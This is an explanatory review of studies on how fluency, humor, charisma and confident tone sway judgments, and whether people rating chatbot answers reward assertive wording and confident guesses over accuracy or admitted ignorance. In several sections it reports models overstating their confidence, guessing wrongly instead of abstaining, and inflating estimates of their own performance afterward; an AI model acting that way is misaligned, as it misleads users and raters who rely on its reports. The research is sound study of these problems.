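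Another explanation for illusions of learning, from Strømsø, is that students are generally bad at judging what they know and tend to overestimate it. This could explain why some of Dr. Fox's listeners thought they had learned something, but not why the fluent and halting groups differed. Viewers were randomly assigned to the videos, so general overconfidence should be about the same in both groups.

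However, these experiments do not isolate ease of processing. Witherby and Carpenter point out that the delivery styles differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The fluent instructor also sounded more confident, so some of the apparent effect of fluency may be due to assertiveness.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

The evidence that fluency makes statements seem truer comes from much simpler materials, such as the colored print in Reber and Schwarz's 1999 experiment. The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they take in a statement and treat that ease as a sign that it is true. This habit makes some sense, because people process familiar statements more easily, and in everyday life they have probably met true statements more often than false ones.

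If people learn from experience to link fluency with truth, different experience should weaken or reverse that link. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by training participants on statements where the ones that were easy to process were mostly false. Participants then judged easy statements as less likely to be true. Fluency therefore works like other learned cues, and feedback can change how people interpret it.

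Follow-up work also shows that the effect of print color depends on context. *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth* (Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, 2008) found the effect when a statement was easier to read than the ones before it, but not when the ease of reading stayed the same. Someone who reads two chatbot answers side by side gets this kind of contrast. Repetition also makes statements easier to process, and its effect is better documented. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put it at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

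An experiment on rhyme varied the wording instead, so it is closer to chatbot answers. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurately various sayings described human behavior. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version that ended in "unmasks", although the two mean the same thing. The difference largely disappeared when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's meaning from its poetic qualities. The pleasing style changed what people believed, but the experiment only tested vague generalizations that nobody could look up.

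### Humor

Humor has a small average effect on persuasion. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies and found a correlation of about .13 between humor and persuasion. If half of an audience heard a funny version of a message and half heard a serious one, a random person who heard the funny version would be more persuaded than a random person who heard the serious one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if humor had no effect.

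*A Meta-Analysis of Humor in Advertising* (Eisend, 2009) found that humor makes people pay more attention to an advertisement and like both it and the brand more, but reduces the credibility of its source. A rater could therefore prefer an answer with jokes in it while finding its claims slightly less believable.

Researchers have proposed that humor can affect persuasion in two opposite ways. It may make a message more persuasive by suppressing counterarguments. Getting a joke takes mental effort that a listener could have spent looking for flaws, and people may not want to argue with someone who amuses them. Humor may also make a message less persuasive, because listeners decide that the speaker is only joking and don't use what they heard to form an opinion.

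*All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) tested how humor affects persuasion, using comedians' material about social issues. Humor was associated with greater liking for the comedian and less counterarguing, but also with more discounting of the message as just a joke, and it did little to change attitudes right away. There was some evidence that the message became more persuasive later, which could happen if people remember the argument but forget that it came from a comedy routine. Raters judge responses immediately, when discounting should be strongest.

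People should also be more likely to discount a claim when it is closely tied to a joke. A satirical monologue makes its argument through jokes, so a listener can dismiss the argument along with them. If a chatbot opens with a pun and then gives a drug dose, the dose is a separate, serious claim. The reader has little reason to discount it, though the pun might still distract them.

Studies suggest that interesting but irrelevant material in a text or lecture, known as "seductive details", can impair learning. Strømsø describes experiments by Harp and Mayer (1998) in which students who read a science text with such details remembered less of the central information and understood it less well. Lehman and colleagues (2007) found the same harm even though readers recognized that the details were less important than the rest. But these studies tested memory and comprehension and did not ask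 readers to find mistakes, so whether a joke makes a rater miss a factual error remains an open question.

### Charisma

Experiments on charisma have mostly measured how people see the speaker and how hard they work for that speaker. *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, 2011) reports two studies in which people learned to use techniques such as metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions, gestures and an animated voice. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 34 managers to training or a control group, and coworkers rated them three months later. In the other, 41 business students recorded a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later, and outside assessors rated the recordings. Across both studies, training raised charisma ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations, and more charismatic speakers also seemed more like leaders.

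Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2022), in *Just Words? Just Speeches?*, hired temporary workers to prepare mailings for a fundraising campaign and had an actor give them either a standard or a charismatic speech beforehand. Workers who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, a gain comparable to that from a financial incentive. This is strong evidence that charisma can motivate people to do a task, but we can learn little from it about whether charisma changes what people believe, because the workers did not have to decide whether anything in the speech was true.

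### Likeable advisers

Humor and charisma could both make speakers more influential by making people like them. In the master's thesis *Confident Bastards*, Norris (2020) varied an adviser's likeability and confidence in one experiment. The 357 students first read a passage, supposedly by their adviser, about something the adviser was proud of. Only one of its two versions made the adviser likeable. The students then did a judge-advisor task with three trivia questions, such as how long African elephants live, in which the adviser was either "virtually certain" or "really not certain".

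Students moved further toward confident advice, which fits the confidence heuristic. Confidence explained about 3.5% of the variation in advice use that was left after accounting for other factors, and likeability explained essentially none. Confidence helped the unlikeable adviser as much as the likeable one, although Norris had predicted that it would backfire for the unlikeable one.

However, the confidence manipulation was much stronger than the likeability one. On a seven-point scale, students rated the confident adviser 3.1 points more confident than the unsure one, but rated the likeable adviser only 0.55 points more likeable than the unlikeable one. A more likeable adviser might have had a clearer effect. The pandemic also forced Norris to move the study online partway through, and the results differed by setting. Students in the laboratory took more advice from the likeable adviser,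 while those online took slightly more from the unlikeable one.

Making the adviser more likeable did not increase advice-taking overall, but students who said they liked their adviser more did follow the advice more, with a correlation of .25. This may be because students came to like advisers whose suggestions seemed useful, not because liking an adviser made them trust the advice. Votes on chatbot answers pose the same problem, since people may call an answer friendly partly because it helped them.

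Likeability has had clearer effects in research on selling. Norris describes an experiment by Reinhard and Messner (2009) in which people read an interview with a man who endorsed a camera. In one version he bragged about his expensive new BMW, and in the other he talked about a new bicycle. People who read about the bicycle liked him more, thought better of the camera and were more willing to buy it. Buying a camera is partly a matter of taste, and likeability may sway people more when they decide what they want than when they estimate a fact such as an elephant's lifespan. No single experiment here compared the two.

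## Does an AI's confident tone show that it is right?

The harm done by rewarding assertive AI answers depends partly on how well an assertive tone predicts correctness, which varies with the model and the task.

Researchers use "confidence" for three things in a language model: the probability it assigns to an answer, the certainty it reports when asked, and the assertiveness of its wording. A model can be high on one of these and low on another.

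### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can compare how much the model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question. Longer answers are harder to measure because a model can phrase the same claim in many ways, which splits the probability among them. Researchers therefore often sample several answers to one question and count how many agree. If eight out of ten name the same city, they put the model's confidence in that city at 0.8. Someone who reads a single answer can't see the token probabilities or how many other answers would agree with it.

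Stated confidence is easier to get, since the researcher only has to ask for it. Some prompts ask for a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (a probability below 10%) to "Almost certain" (above 90%). The model generates this rating as new text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the original answer.

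Assertiveness is a property of an answer's wording, which is often all a rater has to judge the answer by. Researchers usually have another language model score assertiveness. The scoring prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets a scale from 0 for hesitant or non-committal language to 1 for language that "leaves no room for doubt". Such scores can agree well with human judgment. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their scoring model's ratings and people's ratings of short texts.

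### Stated confidence is too high but still informative

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 for an answer and the probability that it was right. All five were overconfident, by between 20 percentage points (o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). Their stated confidence was similar although their accuracy differed greatly, so a reader could have learned little about which of two models was more accurate by comparing how confident they sounded.

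Stated confidence was much more useful for comparing one model's answers to different questions. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points with each 10-point drop in stated confidence. If such a model were right 85% of the time when it said it was 100% sure, it would be right only about 60% of the time when it said it was 90% sure. Stated confidence therefore ranks the answers fairly well but greatly overstates how likely the doubtful ones are to be right.

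People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, and expected to be right 70% of the time. When they felt completely sure, they were right only 81% of the time, making them roughly as overconfident as GPT-4o. But when they called a question a coin toss, they were right 54% of the time, so they had a realistic sense of what they didn't know. People's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the models' (0.08), so a reader's own doubts are a poor guide to the model's.

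In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's, which raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Also showing them the model's stated confidence did not make them significantly more accurate, but it did make them more overconfident, as one would expect if they simply believed the stated confidence.

Chatbots may also overestimate how well they did, even after finishing a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. People and chatbots performed about equally well, and both predicted they would do better than they did. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots tended to raise theirs, if they changed them at all. In the most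 extreme case, Gemini predicted it would recognize an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches, recognized 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognized 14.40.

The researchers collected the data over two years, using updated versions of the chatbots, so the problem was not limited to one release. Gemini's estimate of its total score doesn't show whether it was more confident about the few sketches it got right. The choice of tasks also matters. Danny Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the study, says a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

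### Does the wording reflect the model's certainty?

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's certainty with its tone. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true or false, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score. The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings to score how assertive the explanations were. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both rank the explanations in the same order. Assertiveness mostly stayed near the middle of its range even though certainty varied widely.

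Ghafouri and colleagues measured what they call "internal certainty" by asking the model for a score and rescaling it to fit how often the model had been right on other statements. This is a form of stated confidence. Their result therefore shows that these scores are only weakly connected with how confidently the model writes, and it does not cover token probabilities.

The researchers also had 467 Americans rate how assertive some of the explanations sounded. These ratings correlated fairly well with the automatic scores (0.59) but only weakly with the model's certainty (0.15). The second figure overstates the mismatch between tone and certainty, because GPT-4o had rewritten every explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version. About two thirds of the explanations people read therefore had a tone that was unrelated to the model's certainty by design. But even for explanations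 in their original tone, the correlation was only 0.19 and not statistically significant.

### Tone and correctness in reasoning models

Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gani and colleagues scored the assertiveness of each reasoning step in seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. Here are their averages for two of them:

| Task | DeepSeek-R1-8B: correct / assertiveness | QwQ-32B: correct / assertiveness |
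|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 63% / 0.83 | 87% / 0.75 |
| Legal reasoning | 76% / 0.67 | 82% / 0.62 |
| Multi-step "soft" reasoning | 64% / 0.67 | 65% / 0.54 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40% / 0.74 | 47% / 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6% / 0.68 | 11% / 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded slightly more assertive on the expert questions, where it got 6% right, than on the legal ones, where it got 76% right. QwQ-32B sounded less sure on the expert questions than on mathematics, but it sounded no surer on soft reasoning than on the expert questions, despite being right about six times as often. Tone is a poor guide to which kinds of questions these models can answer. These averages don't show whether correct answers sounded surer than wrong ones within a single task.

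Tone can mislead because the wording doesn't match the model's internal confidence, or because the internal confidence is itself misplaced. Gani and colleagues measure the match at each step as

1 − |assertiveness − internal confidence|

so a step with an assertiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. With one of their three estimates of internal confidence, DeepSeek-R1-8B's overall match was 0.78 on the legal questions and 0.76 on the expert ones. The wording fitted the internal signal about equally well in both cases, but the signal was no lower on the expert questions (0.71, against 0.70 on the legal ones), although the model got almost all of them wrong. Making the wording more faithful would not have exposed those errors.

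Whether a model sounds surer than it is may also depend on how researchers estimate its internal confidence. Across models and tasks, assertiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one from repeated sampling.

Hesitant wording can also be a habit of style. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on another model's reasoning traces, it picked up phrases of doubt and self-correction. Its assertiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in three reasoning models, phrases associated with high or low confidence often had almost no connection with accuracy. A few were associated with lower confidence but higher accuracy.

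On some simpler tasks, wording is a good guide to whether an answer is certain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 150 prompts whose answer was certain and 300 whose answer was only possible. The model stated all 150 certain answers plainly and correctly. On the other 300, it correctly expressed uncertainty 206 times, stated a mere possibility as fact 33 times, and listed the candidates or repeated the constraints 61 times. Because it never hedged on a certain answer, but 33 of its 183 plain assertions (18%) were unjustified, its hedges were a more reliable sign of doubt than its plain assertions were of certainty.

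### Guessing instead of abstaining

The leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in what they do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each one 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

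wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gives the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Small models can have low rates too, such as LFM3-1.7B at 8%. The rate can also change a lot between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 51% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because the firm later removed questions from the test that had become too easy.

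A model with a high rate of wrong guesses on the questions it can't answer may still be right most of the time. Suppose model A can answer 75 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while model B can answer 60 and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest. If both decline the remaining questions, model A gives 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 83% of its answers are right. Model B gives 60 right answers and two wrong ones, so 97% of its answers are right. An answer from model B therefore deserves more trust, even though model A can answer more questions.

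These rates do not measure tone. A wrong date counts the same whether the model states it flatly or adds that it isn't sure, and "I don't know" counts as not attempting the question however firmly the model says it. The 59% shows that GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it could abstain, but not that its guesses sound confident. If they sound like its other answers, though, a reader can't identify them by tone.

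### When the cue is informative

When Gemini 4 Argon answers factual questions like these, that is good evidence that the answer is right, because the model rarely guesses wrongly when it could abstain. An answer from GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker evidence than it would be if that model abstained more. Astra's knowledge partly makes up for this, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the firm's questions correctly.

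Tone seems most useful as a sign of correctness when a model can look up the answer or work out from the prompt whether the answer is certain. It seems least useful on expert questions beyond the model's knowledge, where even its internal confidence can be high when its answer is wrong. But the evidence on wording comes from older or smaller models, and none of these studies compares the tone of the leading models of late 2026 with their correctness.

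A rater also has a harder task than the one these studies measured. Confidence is probably linked to accuracy largely because models are surer about easy questions, but a rater compares two answers to the same question. If the answers come from different models, the similar confidence levels in Sun and colleagues' test suggest that the surer one may not be much more likely to be right. If both come from one model, they may well be both right or both wrong, and then a difference in tone can't help the rater find the correct answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changed fewer than 2% of their answers when Sun and colleagues repeated the questions.

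## Do people rating AI answers reward assertiveness over accuracy?

People who judge AI answers report fewer errors in assertive ones and trust hedged ones less. Tone therefore affects their judgment, but this doesn't prove that they would choose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged right one, because the main experiments didn't offer that choice. Some varied the tone of one answer at a time, and others made people choose between a false answer and no answer.

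### Hidden instructions about tone

In the founding experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. A baseline version had no such instruction. Five models produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

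| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

(The percentages are shares of answers with an error, leaving out refusals.)

As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. If the researchers had only been stricter overall, both counts would have moved in the same direction. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the request. Complex language did not significantly affect how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

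The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned 60 pence per pair of answers however long they took, so every search lowered their hourly pay. They were a little like the people in the weight-guessing study who had to pay to find out whether their adviser was right.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The error counts are stronger evidence than the 0.68 correlation that raters reward a confident tone, though many people cite the correlation.

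### Did tone cause the difference?

The researchers who designed the study also served as its experts, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. If they expected assertive answers to contain hidden mistakes, they may have checked those answers more closely. They also checked few answers of each kind. Their percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. So the assertive answers may not have been less accurate. But nothing suggests they were more accurate, and crowdworkers still reported less than a third as many errors in them as in the cautious ones.

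The hidden instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they sounded. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Cautious models also sometimes gave worse answers when they did answer. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Mistakes may be easier to find in shorter answers, so length could explain part of the difference in missed errors.

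The correlation with quality has a similar problem. The third group of crowdworkers judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an answer may seem persuasive because it is good. Separate groups kept one person's general impression from affecting both scores, but different people could still respond to the same merits. Any refusals in the data would also strengthen the correlation, since they sound timid and get low scores.

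Telling a model to be assertive raised its quality scores only slightly above the baseline, while telling it to be cautious produced the lowest scores. Raters seem to have penalized caution more than they rewarded extra assertiveness, and some of the penalty was fair because the cautious answers were less useful.

The study also happened to test a remedy, asking raters to look for errors. The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave each answer a quality score, and for almost every type of error, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who judged only quality. Looking for mistakes evidently made people give them more weight. But it can't have helped with the mistakes they overlooked, and these same people missed many factual errors in assertive answers.

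### Estimating whether an answer is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations. They asked how likely each answer was to be right, a narrower question that leaves less room for taste. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, but participants saw only the text.

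One of their measures is calibration error. They sorted the judgments into groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of judgments in the group × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|)

If people were always 90% sure of answers that were right 60% of the time, the error would be 0.3. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

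| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Model's own | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | People's, usual wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination | Model's own | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | People's, usual wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

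When answers used the models' usual wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. People greatly overestimated the accuracy of the two older models on the exam questions. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error was not much larger than the model's own.

The choice of questions may partly explain why people overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a wider sample of trivia questions. Someone who expected that accuracy would have been too optimistic in the experiment but not in ordinary use.

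In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Each step down in stated certainty lowered people's estimates for all three models. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

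### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then used the judgments they already had to estimate what would happen if a model's wording reflected its confidence. When the model's confidence in an answer was low, they kept only the judgments of people who had seen the "not sure" version, and they matched the wording to medium and high confidence in the same way. The table's rows for matched wording show that people became noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that their calibration improved for all three models.

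These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cutoffs they tried was 0.649 for discrimination and 0.203 for calibration error, both still better than with the usual wording. They found similar improvements in another experiment with 81 people, where the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound either more or less confident.

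People used tone sensibly once it was informative, so their habit of listening to it was not in itself the problem. Changes in content may also have helped, because the prompt for the least confident version told the model to explain why it was unsure. One such explanation of a physics answer ended by endorsing a different option.

Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one, and a rater only needs to recognize a doubtful answer to score it lower.

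### Preferring a false answer to no answer

Developers often ask raters to choose between two answers. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) gave 74 people this kind of choice, using pairs of ChatGPT responses with identical text. One version put true statements in bold and crossed out false ones in gray, and the other had no marks. People chose the unmarked version 60% of the time.

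Another 75 people had to say after each choice whether a particular sentence in the response was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the unmarked version 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. So the preference largely disappeared when people had a practical use for the marks.

This result shows that some people will give up useful information about accuracy for a cleaner page. Participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater. The result doesn't show that they preferred false statements, because both versions contained the same ones in the same tone.

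The paper's other comparison, which bears more directly on assertiveness, used questions about recent events that ChatGPT could not know about. One response admitted that it might not know the answer, and the other confidently gave a false one. People chose the false response 70% of the time, even though they were told in the instructions that one response contained false information. Adding the true-or-false question and the 30-second penalty barely changed this (68%).

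When asked directly, participants nevertheless rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who value healthy food but choose junk food. A simpler explanation is that participants, who earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, had no use for the answers and so may have picked whichever looked more complete. The significance tests also treat each person's five choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

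Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found a similar pattern with newer models and without telling people which answers were false. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer, a false answer and a refusal for each of 36 general-knowledge questions, and 599 Americans rated 18 responses each. On five-point scales, people rated correct answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones and were about 0.75 points more satisfied with them. They were least satisfied with refusals.

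The reported averages imply that a false answer scored about 1.6 points higher than a refusal, roughly twice the advantage of a correct answer over a false one. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded for guessing whenever it would otherwise have refused, even if every guess was wrong. People who can't tell whether an answer is false may still reasonably prefer a possibly correct one to nothing.

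When refusals were rare, a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were twice as common, the improvement was small and not significant. People's overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it never refused or refused 22% of the time. A developer would therefore see a large penalty for refusing in ratings of single answers but none in ratings of the whole system.

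### Hedged answers

A hedged answer still gives the reader something to use, so it is a better test of how people respond to doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got half of the questions wrong. For some groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Participants could also follow links or search the web.

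| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, which were not statistically significant. Participants may have interpreted the two kinds differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to hard questions or conflicting information.

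The hedges appeared at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They helped because people were agreeing 81% of the time with an AI that was right only half the time, and almost anything that made them more careful would have improved their results. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge reduced people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on questions the AI got right and raised it by 8.4 points on questions it got wrong. If those effects held for other systems, random hedges would do more harm than good once an AI was right more than 74% of the time:

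8.4 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.74

For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. Many chatbots answer ordinary questions more accurately than that, so their hedges would have to appear mostly on wrong answers to be useful.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to feedback. First-person hedges improved people's decisions but made them less willing to use the system. If raters' scores reflect that reluctance, training on the scores would discourage the wording that helped people most. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each of the AI's answers on a five-point scale. The average was 3.66 in the group that saw first-person hedges and 3.95 in the group that saw no hedges. But they did not ask how good or satisfying each answer was, so the effect on raters' scores is still a guess.

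Many people don't notice when an AI overstates its confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who saw an overconfident AI recognized that its displayed confidence was too high. This group followed the AI's wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% among people whose AI displayed well-calibrated confidence.

People can notice an overconfident tone and still find it convincing. In interviews for *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 16 of 21 participants raised the systems' overly confident language as a problem. One said, "It writes so confidently, I feel convinced without even looking at the source." That participant opened the source and found it was bad.

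Results from 2026 are less encouraging for hedging as a remedy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedges placed by researchers, who knew which answers were wrong, with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty. The model's uncertainty flagged 29 wrong answers but also 13 right ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points for the flagged wrong answers and by 18.4 points for correct answers, and neither change was statistically significant. With so few answers, the study could have missed a useful effect, but it found no sign that these hedges helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' hedges did help, which again suggests that the benefit of hedges depends on where they are placed.

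*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Perhaps the marks made the system look careful, or readers assumed that every unmarked word was reliable.

The newer studies test refusals, hedges and displays of uncertainty, but none repeats Hosking and colleagues' comparison of how well people detect errors in assertive and cautious text. The effect could be larger with current models, whose mistakes may be rarer and harder to find, or smaller if their cautious answers are no longer so much less useful. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also points out that these experiments establish the effects of cues under controlled conditions, while people in real conversations meet many cues at once.

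### Confidence that people read into AI

People may also think an AI is more confident than its behavior suggests. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 506 participants in total. In most of them, participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then guessed how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent was presented as a person, a robot or a computer algorithm. The same rules generated the choices and response times for human and artificial agents, but participants consistently thought the artificial ones were more confident.

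The difference also appeared with general-knowledge questions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs helped cause the difference. People apparently reason that a machine is good at such tasks, so it must be sure of its choices.

The agents in these experiments were not chatbots and wrote no explanations, so the effect may differ for written answers. When a rater compares two AI answers, any extra confidence in AI should apply to both and have little influence on the choice. It could matter more when raters score answers one at a time or compare an AI's answer with a person's, because they may see less need to check what the AI wrote. The effect was weaker when the agents judged emotions, a more subjective task, so it may be strongest for factual questions, where checking is most useful.

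## What do large collections of preference votes reward?

Collections of preference votes record which unaltered answers raters prefer, often to questions the raters wrote themselves. In three large public collections, longer and better-formatted answers tend to win. Confident answers also tend to win, by about as much as answers that look more correct. Few comparisons include humor, but humorous answers usually do well. These are correlations, so unlike an experiment, they can't show what caused a vote.

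The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores.

### Finding traits in existing votes

Arena's votes don't come with reasons. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, therefore look for traits that go with winning. They give an AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each pair of answers and a list of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements". For each trait, the annotator picks the answer that shows more of it, or reports that the trait doesn't separate the two. The researchers compare these picks with the raters' votes and calculate

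strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. Random picks would match the vote half the time, so here κ is 2 × agreement − 1. Suppose the annotator sees a difference in confidence in 40 of 100 pairs, and raters voted for the more confident answer in 30 of those 40. Relevance is 0.4, agreement is 0.75 and κ is 0.5. Multiplying relevance by κ gives a strength of 0.2. If raters had voted for the less confident answer in 30 of the 40, the strength would be −0.2.

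The Arena results come from 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024:

| Trait | Pairs where it applied | Raters chose the answer with more of it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Verbosity | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Creativity and originality | 22% | 65% | 0.07 |
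| Enthusiastic tone | 18% | 59% | 0.03 |
| Humor | 5% | 69% | 0.02 |
| Friendly tone | 36% | 53% | 0.02 |
| Admitting limitations or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| Refusing to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |

(The third column converts κ back into an approximate share of votes.)

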